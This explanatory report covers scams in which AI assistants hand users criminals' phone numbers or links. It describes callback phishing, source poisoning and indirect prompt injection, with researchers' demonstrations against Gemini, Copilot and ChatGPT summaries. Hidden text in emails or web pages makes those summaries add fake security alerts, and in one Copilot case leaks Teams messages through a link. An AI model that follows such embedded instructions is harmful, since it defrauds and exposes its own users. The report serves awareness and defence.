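# Phone Numbers and Links as the Payload of Scams Delivered Through AI Assistants

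## How a scam reaches someone through an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. AI Overviews, the summary Google places above its search results, works similarly. People now ask these programs for things they used to look up themselves, such as an airline's phone number or a bank's login page. Sometimes the answer contains a phone number or web address that belongs to a criminal, and anyone who uses it reaches the criminal instead of the company.

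The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers*, an entry in its AI incident log, records unauthorised charges and financial losses among people who rang false customer support numbers. The entry's summary, which is machine-written, doesn't give the number of victims or the amount lost. For scale, *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, 2026) reports that three Israeli security researchers had detected active campaigns against 374 well-known brands.

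### The older scams behind it

Phishing is the attempt to obtain sensitive information by posing as someone trustworthy. The standard example is an email with a bank's logo and a link to a copy of the bank's login page. Some definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, define phishing in terms of email and websites, while a broader one covers any electronic communication. In nearly all of them the criminal approaches the victim, but with an AI assistant the victim asks a question first and gets the false phone number or link in the reply.

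Voice phishing, or vishing, is phishing by phone. TechTarget's *vishing (voice or VoIP phishing)* defines it as the use of telephone technology to trick people into revealing sensitive data. For example, a caller might claim to be from a bank's fraud team and ask for a card's security code.

In callback phishing, the victim calls the scammer. Wyoming Enterprise Technology Services, the state government's IT department, describes a message that gives a phone number instead of the link used in ordinary phishing emails. The person who answers pretends to be from the organisation that supposedly sent the message and presses the caller for passwords or payment details. Security companies also call this telephone-oriented attack delivery.

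The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Targeting Law Firms* (2025) describes one such operation. The group poses as a well-known subscription business and emails people about a charge, which it keeps small to avoid arousing suspicion. Recipients have to phone to cancel. The person who answers emails them a link that installs remote access software, and the group then copies files and demands a ransom for them. In March 2025, the group also began calling employees directly and posing as their company's IT department, which is ordinary voice phishing. The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026) reports that the group was still operating a year later, by phone and email and occasionally by sending someone to the victim's office.

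Security specialists call the part of an attack that does the harm its payload. A computer virus carries code as its payload, while the payload in callback phishing is a contact detail and the words that urge someone to use it. A contact detail is anything a person can use to reach someone (a phone number, link, email address or QR code). For example, the payload might be a support number below a claim that an account will close tonight. The deadline is an urgency cue.

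The lure is the message around the payload that gives the reader a reason to act. Cisco Talos, in *Insights into the clustering and reuse of phone numbers in scam emails*, breaks a lure into a business context (such as a refund), a psychological trigger (such as fear), a call to action and an impersonated brand. In an email, the criminal has to supply all four, but a person who asks an assistant how to reach an airline about a refund has already supplied the context and the brand.

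### From a false detail to a phone call

An assistant can answer from what its model retained in training, or it can give a web-grounded answer, which draws on text it fetches when the user asks. For example, if someone asks when a bank branch closes, the assistant searches the web, reads a few pages and reports the hours with links to those pages.

According to NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the software selects pages or documents that seem relevant to the question and adds their text to the model's input, alongside the question and the operator's standing instructions. Many of the weaknesses arise because the model has no separate channels for data and instructions, so a sentence on a web page can work as a command. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

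A scam that uses this machinery passes through four steps:

1. A false contact detail enters the material from which the assistant writes, or the model makes one up.
2. The assistant repeats the detail in an answer.
3. The person acts on it by calling, clicking or scanning.
4. The attacker takes over, by phone or on a website.

In the campaigns that Globes reported, attackers post false support numbers on government, academic and social media sites. A customer asks an AI assistant about cancelling a flight, gets one of these numbers in the answer and rings it. A professional-sounding call centre then helps with the request and charges far more than the official rate. Because callers may get what they asked for, some probably never learn that they were not speaking to the airline.

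The results of the second step vary. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported a test in which the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky shop in 15 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 percent and Gemini in 4 percent. Of the answers that showed one, 57 percent recommended it, 34 percent mentioned it without comment and 9 percent warned the shopper away. Podqi counted sellers of knock-off goods as risky along with sites that impersonate a retailer, so these rates overstate how often a shopper would meet an impostor.

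The third step sets these scams apart from attacks in which the assistant does the damage itself, such as by forwarding a user's private emails to a stranger. Those attacks may be complete before anyone reads the answer, whereas in a contact-detail scam nothing is lost until a person calls the number or types in a password. The company that runs the assistant usually can't see what happens next, because the conversation has moved to a phone line or website it does not control.

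### Three ways in

A false contact detail can get into an answer through an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in an email, page or file and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs to control only something the assistant will read, not the assistant itself. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described an email whose invisible text made Gemini's summary end with a false security warning and a number to call. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection, as NIST points out, whereas in a direct injection the user types the rogue instruction.

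In source poisoning, the attacker publishes a false statement where an assistant will find it, and the assistant repeats it without needing any hidden instructions. For example, *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports that fake call-centre numbers in Google's results cost travellers thousands of dollars. NIST has a related category, knowledge base poisoning, for false documents in the collection that a system searches, and classifies it as indirect prompt injection. For contact details, it makes sense to keep source poisoning separate from indirect prompt injection, because a filter that removes commands from web pages won't remove a wrong phone number for an airline.

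The model can also invent a phone number or link, an error that researchers call hallucination. For example, a model asked for a small hotel's phone number might give one that has the right area code and length but belongs to someone else. The error becomes a scam only if a criminal already controls the invented number or address, or acquires it later, for instance by registering a web address that models tend to make up.

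| Route | Does it need an attacker? | Does the assistant malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in content | Yes: someone who can put text in front of the assistant, for instance by sending an email | Yes: it carries out text that it should only have read or summarised |
| A false detail planted in a source | Yes: someone who can publish where the assistant searches | Not in the narrow sense: it reports correctly what a false page states |
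| A detail the model invents | Not for the error, only for the scam that may follow | Yes: it presents as fact something that no source supports |

A planted detail is difficult for engineers to diagnose because they could replay the whole exchange and find every component working as designed. On all three routes, the person reading the answer sees a number or a link in confident prose. To tell which route a detail took, an investigator needs the text that was in the assistant's context when it answered. A single page can also combine routes by including both a false number and a hidden instruction to prefer it.

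These scams differ from those in which criminals use AI as a tool. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes Xanthorox, a paid service that generates phishing emails, malicious software and deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people). The criminal uses that system, and the victim receives its output through an ordinary inbox or phone. In the scams described above, the victim uses the AI assistant and gets the false phone number or link from a program they chose and probably trust. One operation can combine both methods, since criminals may use software to write the planted pages and a synthetic voice to answer the phone.

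### The first demonstrations

Earlier work had shown that language models could write convincing phishing emails. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out that a model inside a search engine could also deliver the scam, to people who might trust a search engine's output more than an email. At the time, prompt injection still mostly meant users tampering with their own chatbots. Vice gave the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's new search chatbot, Bing Chat, to disclose its initial instructions.

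The paper introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and sorted the possible harms into six groups: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. Under fraud it listed assistants that present scam websites as trustworthy or ask users outright for their passwords. (The paper often uses "payload" for the planted instructions themselves, and not for what the user finally sees.)

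The researchers tested their own mock applications and Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read whatever page was open. The researchers put instructions in invisible comments in web pages stored on their own computers, opened the pages in Edge and chatted as an ordinary user would. According to *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate*, the team's web page about a related demonstration, the page only had to be open, and the user did not have to ask about it.

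In the fraud test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to persuade the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. The text did not specify how to persuade them, but Bing Chat's reply added urgency: "Hurry up, this offer is valid only for a limited time." In another test, the hidden text told the chatbot only to get the user to follow a link, and the chatbot described the link as an urgent security update for the browser. An attacker may therefore need to supply only the contact detail and a goal, and the model will write the lure. Greshake and colleagues thought a less noticeable variant was more dangerous, in which the link simply appeared among the suggestions for further information, where ordinary answers also have links.

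The paper demonstrates the attacks but reports no success rates, which the researchers considered hard to measure because live conversations change from one session to the next. They planted nothing on the public web, to avoid harming anyone, and did not test the attacks on users, so the results do not show how many people would have clicked. Some of the chatbot's attempts at persuasion were blatant enough to put a user off. But the hidden instructions often worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left spelling mistakes in them to show how little skill the attack required.

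In one of the experiments, the hidden text made Bing Chat garble its search queries, so the search returned irrelevant pages. The chatbot sometimes made up an answer to the original question anyway and cited those pages. A citation next to a phone number therefore doesn't prove that the number came from the cited page.

Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft. For a time, Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's hosting service, where the team had put its demonstration page, but the same attack could still work from other sites. By March 2025, NIST had added the scenario to its taxonomy, warning that attackers could use indirect prompt injection to recommend fraudulent products or send people to fake login pages. NIST based this warning on published research and cited no cases with victims.

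The 2023 paper covered source poisoning in much less detail, with a single sentence on how malicious actors could flood the internet with false content to dominate chatbots' summaries. This is how the overcharged callers in the 2026 Globes report got the phone numbers they called.

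## Why the attack ends in a phone number or a link

Someone who plants text in an email or a web page has little control over what an assistant does with it. The assistant may shorten the text, reword it or mix it with material from other pages. If the assistant can only write answers, the attacker can't make it run a program or transfer money, and has to get the reader to act instead.

A contact detail suits an attacker in this position. A phone number is about a dozen characters long, and a summary that includes it has to copy it exactly for it to work. A long explanation of why the reader should hand over their card details probably wouldn't survive summarising, but the person who answers the phone can give it later.

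A phone number in plain text also gives security software little to detect. Figueroa noted that the false Gemini warning needed no link, script or attachment, and that spam filters would find only harmless prose in the email. Rules that make an assistant ask before it sends a message or opens a file don't help either, because the assistant only displays text. Once the victim calls, neither the mail filter nor the assistant can monitor the conversation.

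A reader can't tell who owns a phone number by looking at it, whereas a web address contains a name that a careful person can compare with the company's. Looking the number up may not help. Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis (2016), in *Dial One for Scam*, studied fake virus warnings that tell people to call technical support, and checked 1,581 of the scammers' numbers against lookup websites and caller-identification apps. Some apps listed scam numbers as legitimate repair businesses, or as Dell or McAfee, with positive reviews.

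A phone call also makes it easier for the criminal to get paid. A thief with a stolen card number still has to turn it into money, whereas Miramirkhani and colleagues point out that the victims of these calls accept the charge willingly.

### The parts of a lure

The attacker still needs a person to make the call, so the lure has to persuade them to do it. A complete lure has four parts: a claimed authority, a problem, an urgency cue and the contact detail. In Figueroa's example, the warning had authority because it appeared in a summary that Google's own product had written. The problem was a compromised Gmail password. There was no deadline, but the word "warning" and the thought of a stranger reading one's email made it urgent. The contact detail was a toll-free number with a reference code like one a real support desk might issue.

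The claimed authority makes the message believable, the problem gives the reader a reason to call, and the urgency discourages the reader from checking first, for instance by ringing the number on the back of a bank card. According to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. The criminals then persuade people to move their money to "protect" it, so a victim can lose everything in the account.

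An unsolicited warning needs urgency because the reader had no plan to call anyone. Given an hour, they might sign in to their account the usual way and find nothing wrong. But a traveller who asks an assistant for an airline's number already has a problem and trusts the airline to handle it, so the attacker has to falsify only the contact detail. A deadline would add little and might look odd.

Fake technical support can be frightening or calm. The pages that Miramirkhani and colleagues collected were frightening. Of these, 87 percent played an alarm or a spoken warning on a loop, and 49 percent padded their pop-up messages with blank space to push the browser's "stop these messages" box out of view. *By Hook or by Crook* (2017) looked for scams through search engines. Over eight months, its system found more than 9,000 web domains and 3,365 phone numbers connected with fake support. Many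 of the pages were calm and professional, and they stayed online much longer than the frightening ones, perhaps because they gave visitors less reason to complain. The study shows that criminals were using calm pages to scam people looking for help years before AI assistants answered such searches. It doesn't show that the calm version earns more, because it measured how long pages lasted and not how many visitors called.

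### Phone number, link, QR code or email address

The four kinds of contact detail differ in how much a victim can check and how long they are useful to the attacker.

| Contact detail | What the victim can inspect | Which filters apply | Cost to the attacker | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Country and area code, which the attacker can choose | Lookup sites and call-screening apps, with poor coverage | Low, especially for internet numbers bought in bulk | Often a day in recent email scams, but years in some older frauds |
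| Link | The domain name, unless a link shortener hides it | Blocklists, antivirus software and password managers | Low, with cheap domains and free hosting | Often a few days |
| QR code | Nothing until a phone decodes it | Few on the computer that displays it | Almost nothing beyond the page it opens | As long as the page behind it |
| Email address | The name and domain | Spam filters and account suspension | Virtually nothing | Usually short, because providers close reported accounts |

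Links face the most checks, but many get through. Miramirkhani and colleagues found 7 percent of 1,524 scam domains in a combined set of popular blocklists. Only 16 were listed on the day the researchers first saw them. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 31,288 links from scam messages posted on Reddit. VirusTotal, a service that checks links with more than 70 security products, had never analysed 71 percent of them, or 90 percent of those from 2025. Some of the links led to ordinary services such as WhatsApp, so not all were dangerous in themselves.

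A QR code bypasses the checks on a desktop computer because the victim opens the link on a phone. *ChatGPhish*, a report by the security company Permiso on scam content displayed in ChatGPT, lists the checks bypassed: the preview shown when a user hovers over a link, the browser's blocklist and the password manager's check that the domain matches. The phone may have its own protections, but a company that guards its office computers doesn't necessarily control its employees' phones. QR codes also get past mail filters that search for suspicious words. Cisco Talos' *PDFs portable documents or perfect deliveries for phish* explains that to read a message embedded as an image in an attached document, a filter has to convert it to text, which takes computing time and produces errors.

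An email address is less useful to the attacker than a phone number or a link. The victim has to write and wait for a reply, which leaves time for doubt, and the exchange stays in a mailbox where the provider's filters may still catch it.

A phone number gives the attacker a live conversation with the victim. Cisco Talos attributes the success of callback phishing partly to people's belief that the phone is a secure way to reach an organisation, and partly to the attacker's chance to respond to the victim's emotions during the call. Text-message scams also seem to be moving towards conversation. In Lu and Butler's collection of scams posted by Reddit users, those that ask for a reply roughly doubled each year between 2020 and 2025, while those that ask for a click grew by 57 percent a year. These figures also reflect changes in what people choose to report.

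### Phone numbers as criminal infrastructure

A callback operation needs phone numbers, a way to put them in front of people, and staff to answer calls. Of these, the numbers are the easiest for outsiders to track. *The role of phone numbers in understanding cyber-crime schemes* (Costin, Isacenkova and colleagues, 2013) examines whether phone numbers could reveal how criminal groups work. It focuses mainly on the "Nigerian" scam, in which a stranger promises an inheritance or a lottery win and then asks for money in advance.

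SysSec's *Internet Fraud* (2013), a report from a European research project, maps the links between 67,244 phone numbers, taken from public reports of scams between 2009 and 2012, and the email addresses that appeared with them. In the larger clusters, a few phone numbers connected many email addresses. Scammers had to keep opening new email accounts as providers shut the old ones, but they held on to their phone numbers, which usually cost money.

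The researchers concluded that 37 percent of the numbers in those clusters had been used by more than one scammer, though some of these apparent scammers may have been the same person using several email addresses. There is firmer evidence that the numbers lasted. In August 2012, the researchers checked mobile operators' records for numbers that had appeared in scams between January and June, and 73 percent were still connected to the network.

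Some numbers made money from the call itself. Just over half of the collection were British "personal" numbers, which forward calls to another phone, often abroad. The caller paid a high rate, and the operator passed part of it to whoever had registered the number. Four of 88 operators supplied more than 90 percent of these numbers. Miramirkhani and colleagues found a similar concentration in the United States, where four of 15 telephone companies accounted for more than 90 percent of the toll-free numbers in their study.

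Recent callback scams change phone numbers much more often. Cisco Talos tracked emails impersonating PayPal, Norton LifeLock, McAfee and Best Buy's Geek Squad from 26 February to 31 March 2026 and found 1,652 phone numbers. Only 108, or about 6.5 percent, were active for more than one day, and none appeared on more than four days in a row. Talos also gives a median lifespan of about 14 days. That can't be the median for all 1,652 numbers, and it seems inconsistent with Talos's own statement that most lasted two to six days.

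Internet telephony explains much of the change. A scammer can order numbers automatically from a provider that sells them to software developers, often in consecutive blocks. When a phone company blocks one number, the scammer moves to the next. Scammers also stop using some numbers for a few days and then return to them, which Talos thinks is meant to evade detection. Mobile numbers are harder to get in bulk because they usually require physical SIM cards and stricter identity checks, but scammers still use them. They also use landlines, because a local area code helps a scammer pass as a nearby bank or utility.

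Even so, the criminals have reasons to reuse a number. A victim may need to ring back, and a new number costs money. Warnings about phone numbers also spread slowly, because email security companies rarely share these warnings with the services that rate callers. In one campaign, the same number appeared in emails impersonating PayPal and Norton LifeLock, so people who rang about either company reached the same call centre. Talos therefore recommends that investigators group scams by phone number rather than by the sender's address.

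Scammers who plant a number on a web page for assistants to find gain less from rotating it. The page may take weeks to attract notice, and the number has to keep working for as long as assistants repeat it. Planted numbers may therefore last longer than those in emails, which would make them easier to investigate, but none of these studies tracked numbers in assistants' answers.

Some scammers could also measure which of their pages led people to call. About 10 percent of the domains in *Dial One for Scam* fetched phone numbers through a legitimate marketing service, which could assign a new number to each visitor, forward the call to the right call centre and calculate what share of visitors called.

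### What happens on the call

With their university's permission, Miramirkhani and colleagues posed as inexperienced computer users and called 60 of the scammers. They gave the scammers access to disposable virtual computers that contained no malware, and recorded everything.

Calls began with the scammer asking why the victim had rung. The scammer then guided the victim through installing a remote-access program, which lets someone else control the computer. The scammers used the same products as real support staff, and two of these products accounted for 81 percent of the calls. One maker, TeamViewer, displayed a prominent warning against letting strangers connect. Some scammers worked the warning into their story to reassure the victim, and others avoided such warnings by supplying old versions of the software.

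The scammer then gave a fake diagnosis. In 67 percent of calls, the scammer opened a list of Windows services and said hackers had stopped the ones that were off, though many are normally off. In 40 percent, the scammer ran a command that only lists files and typed a false virus alert while the list scrolled past. The alert appeared when the list ended, as though the computer had produced it.

The scammers took an average of 17 minutes to mention the price. They were mostly kind and patient, and one explained which key on the keyboard had the Windows flag on it. In the five calls that the researchers transcribed, the scammers spoke nearly three times as many words as the caller. They were in no hurry, whatever urgency the warning page had created, probably because a caller who has spent a quarter of an hour on a problem is more willing to pay to fix it.

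The average price was $290.90, with offers ranging from $69.99 to $999.99. Most scammers offered two or three packages, priced so that the middle one looked like the best value. In the last ten calls, the researchers said they didn't believe the diagnosis. Six scammers stayed polite and pointed to their company's website, while the others became rude and soon ended the call.

These were organised businesses. In 62 percent of the calls, the researchers could hear other people in the background, often using the same phrases. To estimate the size of the call centres, the team had 20 volunteers ring the same number at once, and repeated this for ten numbers. On average, 11 of the 20 reached a scammer within 90 seconds.

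The researchers never paid, so they couldn't observe what happened after a purchase. Their calls are also a decade old and cover only one kind of scam. A fake airline service desk, like those in the Globes report, can skip the diagnosis because the caller already has a real problem.

### Reported losses

The newest US figures show how much people lose through each channel, but they don't separate scams that began with an AI assistant. The FTC (2026) classifies reports by how the scam started, and Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) gives the matching dollar amounts.

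| How the scam started | Share of 2025 reports with a loss | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 28% | $2.1 billion |
| Website or app | 31% | $1.1 billion |
| Phone call | 11% | $1.1 billion |
| Text message | 7% | $639 million |
| Email | 10% | $569 million |

Phone calls and websites cost people about the same in total, but calls account for far fewer of the reports, so the average loss in a scam that began with a call was nearly three times as large. Text messages were the contact method scammers used most often, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, but they were comparatively unprofitable. Among people aged 80 and over, phone calls caused the largest losses of any method.

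The categories record only the first contact. Someone who calls a number from a scam email would presumably count under email, even if the theft happened on the phone. Someone who got the number from ChatGPT might choose "website or app" or write in another answer, and the percentages exclude write-in answers.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, sorts losses by type of crime, not by contact method. Fake technical and customer support accounted for $2.13 billion of the $20.9 billion in total losses, with 47,794 complaints averaging about $44,700 each. The average for phishing and spoofing was about $1,100. The gap between typical victims is probably smaller, because a few very large losses can raise these averages and many people who report phishing messages lost nothing. Still, $44,700 is far more than the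 few hundred dollars that scammers asked for in 2016.

In the worst cases, scammers go beyond card payments and use couriers to collect cash or gold. The FBI counted about 725 such complaints, many involving victims who had first dealt with a fake support desk or government office. The victims lost $311.8 million, or about $430,000 each. The FBI also labels some complaints as AI-related (22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million), but it describes them as cases in which criminals used AI as a tool.

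Quartz (2026) reports that about four in five of the roughly one million people who complained to the FTC about an impostor scam in 2025 lost no money. Among the rest, the median loss was $700. Many victims never complain. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8 percent of people who had experienced mass-market fraud reported it to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau.

### What a false number is worth

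An attacker's expected return from one question put to an assistant depends on four things, less the cost:

expected return = chance shown × chance acted on × chance of payment × amount taken − cost

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50,000 people ask an assistant for an airline's refund line, and a criminal has planted a false number for it. The assistant shows the false number in 2 percent of its answers. Of those who see it, 30 percent call, since they already wanted to, and 20 percent of callers pay $300 each. The planted pages and phone line cost $1,500, and staff time costs $5 per call.

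For comparison, suppose another criminal sends 50,000 emails with hidden instructions, and 2 percent of the recipients see a false warning in an assistant's summary. Only 3 percent of those who see it call the number, because they weren't planning to call anyone. Everything else is the same.

| | False refund line | Unsolicited warning |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the number | 1,000 | 1,000 |
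| People who ring | 300 | 30 |
| People who pay | 60 | 6 |
| Money taken | $18,000 | $1,800 |
| Cost | $3,000 | $1,650 |
| Profit | $15,000 | $150 |

Unsolicited warnings are barely profitable at $300 a victim. To make them worthwhile, the criminal has to frighten more people into calling or take much more from each. Fake bank alerts do both, which may be why they are among the costliest scams in the FTC's figures.

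Of these factors, an assistant seems most likely to raise the chance that someone acts on the number. On a page of search results, the false number may appear beside the airline's real website, but an assistant that gives a single number leaves the user with nothing to compare it with. If this doubled the share of people who called the false refund line, from 30 to 60 percent, the profit would rise from $15,000 to $31,500. An assistant can also make people more likely to see the number, by picking an obscure page that few of them would have opened. Once someone calls, the outcome depends mostly on the person who answers.

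Miramirkhani and colleagues made an estimate along these lines. Misconfigured servers let them count 1.69 million internet addresses that visited 142 scam domains over two months. They assumed that 2 percent of visitors paid an average of $290, which comes to more than $9.7 million. They measured the visitor count and the price themselves but took the 2 percent from research on fake antivirus software. They couldn't observe how likely a visitor was to call and pay, which is also the hardest number to observe for assistants.

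The company that runs an assistant has the most control over how often the false number appears. In the invented refund example, the criminal breaks even when the assistant shows it in about one answer in 550. If each victim paid $3,000 instead of $300, the break-even point would fall to about one in 6,000. An error rate low enough to make a small overcharging scheme unprofitable could therefore still leave a profit for a scam that empties bank accounts.

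## Hidden instructions that make an assistant issue a false warning

An unsolicited warning is harder to deliver through an assistant than a false refund line, because the assistant has to raise a subject the user never mentioned. Between July 2025 and May 2026, security researchers got Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT to issue such warnings. Each time, the user asked for a summary of an email or web page and got one, followed by a false alert the attacker wrote. All three attacks were demonstrations, and the researchers reported no victims.

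### A password warning in Gmail

A researcher known as blurrylogic submitted the Gemini attack to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI products. Figueroa, who manages the programme, published it on 10 July 2025.

The attacker needs to control only the body of an email. Emails can use HTML, the language of web pages, which lets a sender choose the size and colour of each passage. In the demonstration, the sender wrote an ordinary message and added an instruction to Gemini in invisible text, so the recipient saw a normal email with some blank space.

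The attack takes effect only when the recipient clicks "Summarize this email". Gemini then reads the email's underlying code, including the hidden instruction, and ends its summary with the password warning and phone number. Gemini copied this text exactly as the attacker wrote it, whereas in the 2023 Bing Chat tests the model composed the lure itself.

Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate. A criminal could send the email in bulk, but only recipients who asked for a summary would see the warning. Figueroa was more worried about newsletters and automated customer service emails. A criminal who broke into one company's mailing system could send the hidden text to thousands of customers from an address they already trusted. Figueroa said the same method should also work in Google Docs and Drive, but gave no test results for them.

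Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* also got the attack to work, using a link in place of the phone number. Gemini told the user to visit the link and change their password. Neither account gives the number of failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

According to SC Media, Google said it had found no sign of anyone using the method. According to Fox News, it also said it was deploying updated safeguards. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) describes two of Google's defences. Google trains its models on a growing collection of malicious instructions, and Gemini removes suspicious links from summaries. Removing links would stop the reporter's version but not the original, which contained only a phone number.

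It's unclear whether the original attack still works. It got past defences that Google had published against similar attacks before July 2025. In October 2025, OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) recorded a variant, which Google declined to patch, that hides commands in invisible characters. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote on behalf of Google's AI security team that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". None of these sources reports a new test of the original email.

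### Three versions of Copilot

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, describes a similar attack on Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Outlook, Teams and its other office software. As before, the attacker only needs to send an email with hidden text, and the user asks for a summary. The researcher Andi Ahmeti compared three places where a user can ask for the summary.

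| Where the user asks | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| "Summarize" button above an Outlook message | Blocked the most obvious attempt. With longer emails, it sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the attacker's text |
| Copilot chat panel beside the message in Outlook | Usually ignored the instruction or gave no summary, but followed it in some email programs |
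| Copilot chat in Teams | Most often gave a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end |

In Ahmeti's first test, the added text gave Copilot a harmless instruction to end its answer with a film catchphrase. Copilot flagged the email and produced no summary. When Ahmeti put the same kind of instruction in a longer, more businesslike email, the Teams version followed it. The extra text may have made the instruction harder to detect for whatever filter had caught the first one. Permiso doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so the ranking of the three interfaces is only an impression.

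Most users think of Copilot as one product, so someone who can't get a summary in Outlook may try Teams, where the attack was more likely to succeed.

In the full demonstration, the summary ended with an "Action Required" section that looked like a notice from Microsoft. It reported a sign-in from an unrecognised device and offered a link for securing the account.

Copilot can also search a user's Teams messages and files, depending on their employer's settings. In one test, the hidden text made Copilot look up recent Teams messages and put some of their content into the attacker's link, so clicking it could send that content to the attacker. An attacker normally gets nothing from a phishing link unless the victim types something into the page it opens, but this link could send information even if the victim closed the page at once.

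Microsoft confirmed that it could reproduce the behaviour and listed it as CVE-2026-26133 in the public catalogue of software flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10, listed no known exploitation, and considered future exploitation "less likely". The score is based on a high potential for loss of confidential information and a low potential for altered content, so it mostly reflects the theft of messages. A false warning with only a phone number would presumably score lower, though it might cost the victim more.

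Official records support Microsoft's statement about exploitation, but only for the first few days. GCVE (2026) shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation on 16 March, four days after Microsoft and Permiso disclosed the flaw. Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, likewise reported that the findings did not indicate widespread use by criminals.

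The Copilot attack probably no longer works as Ahmeti demonstrated it. According to Permiso, Microsoft confirmed on 11 March that its fix had reached every affected product. Microsoft's ratings also list an official fix, and GCVE lists the Android app as vulnerable only below a certain version number, so Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) looks out of date in stating that no fixed version is known. stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another command-injection flaw in Copilot, published on 7 May, that could also expose information.

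### A web page that adds an account alert

Both email attacks require the attacker to get a message to the victim. ChatGPhish, which Permiso published on 29 May 2026, instead requires the victim to visit a web page where the attacker controls some of the text, such as the introductory page of a software project on the code-hosting site GitHub.

The user opens the page in Firefox and chooses the browser's option to summarise it with ChatGPT. In the demonstration, the planted text was written as a formatting rule for the summary. ChatGPT described the project correctly, then added a notice that a new device had been connected to the user's account, with a link to click. Permiso got the same result with an ordinary web page on its own server, so the problem was not specific to GitHub. Firefox only passed the page's content to ChatGPT and was not at fault.

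In another version, the notice included a QR code instead of the link. The code was an image on a server the researchers controlled, and ChatGPT's website loaded it automatically. The server then received the reader's IP address, some browser details and the exact time the answer appeared. An attacker would get this information even if nobody scanned the code, and could use it to confirm that a particular person had read the page and then contact them some other way.

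The Hacker News described the attack as a hypothetical scenario, and Permiso gave no example of criminals using it. The software company CloudEagle says that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published its findings. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures*, OpenAI had closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one and did not appear to have fixed the problem. This evidence dates from May and June 2026, so OpenAI may since have changed how ChatGPT handles such pages.

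The Hacker News also lists a similar attack on BrowserOS, a browser with an AI assistant. Hidden instructions in a legitimate-looking article made the assistant write a summary that persuaded users to approve an authorisation step. BrowserOS's developers have fixed the flaw.

### Why the model follows the hidden text

All three attacks work because a model has no separate channel for instructions and can take a stranger's text as a command, a weakness that NIST compared to SQL injection. Developers train newer models to give priority to the operator and the user, but this reduces the problem only somewhat, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

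The hidden instructions in the three demonstrations asked the model to add to its summary, while many prompt injections tell the model to drop its task for another. The model could therefore do what both the user and the attacker wanted, which might have made the attack harder to resist. The result is also less suspicious because the user gets the summary they asked for.

Figueroa also thought Gemini gave the hidden text higher priority because a label made it look like a message from an administrator. This is plausible, but the published example doesn't include a comparison without the label.

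Hiding the text works because a mail program shows people the email with the sender's styling applied, while the model receives the words but not the rendered page. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested how much the format given to the model matters. They took 100 prompt injections from real web pages and, in 5,200 runs, asked 13 models to summarise the pages, each supplied in four formats.

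| Format given to the model | Runs in which it followed the injection | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, without any formatting code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete response from the web server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues think that plain text did worst because removing the code also removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so a sentence that was invisible on the page looks like any other. The low rates for the two longest formats are partly misleading because many of those pages were too long for the models to process. The snapshots are a better comparison because they caused few errors and still reduced the rate by more than two-thirds.

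Small models followed the injections most often, in 8 percent of the plain-text runs. Closed commercial models did so in only 5 of 800 runs across all formats, or 0.6 percent. In six runs, a model warned about the injected instruction but followed it anyway.

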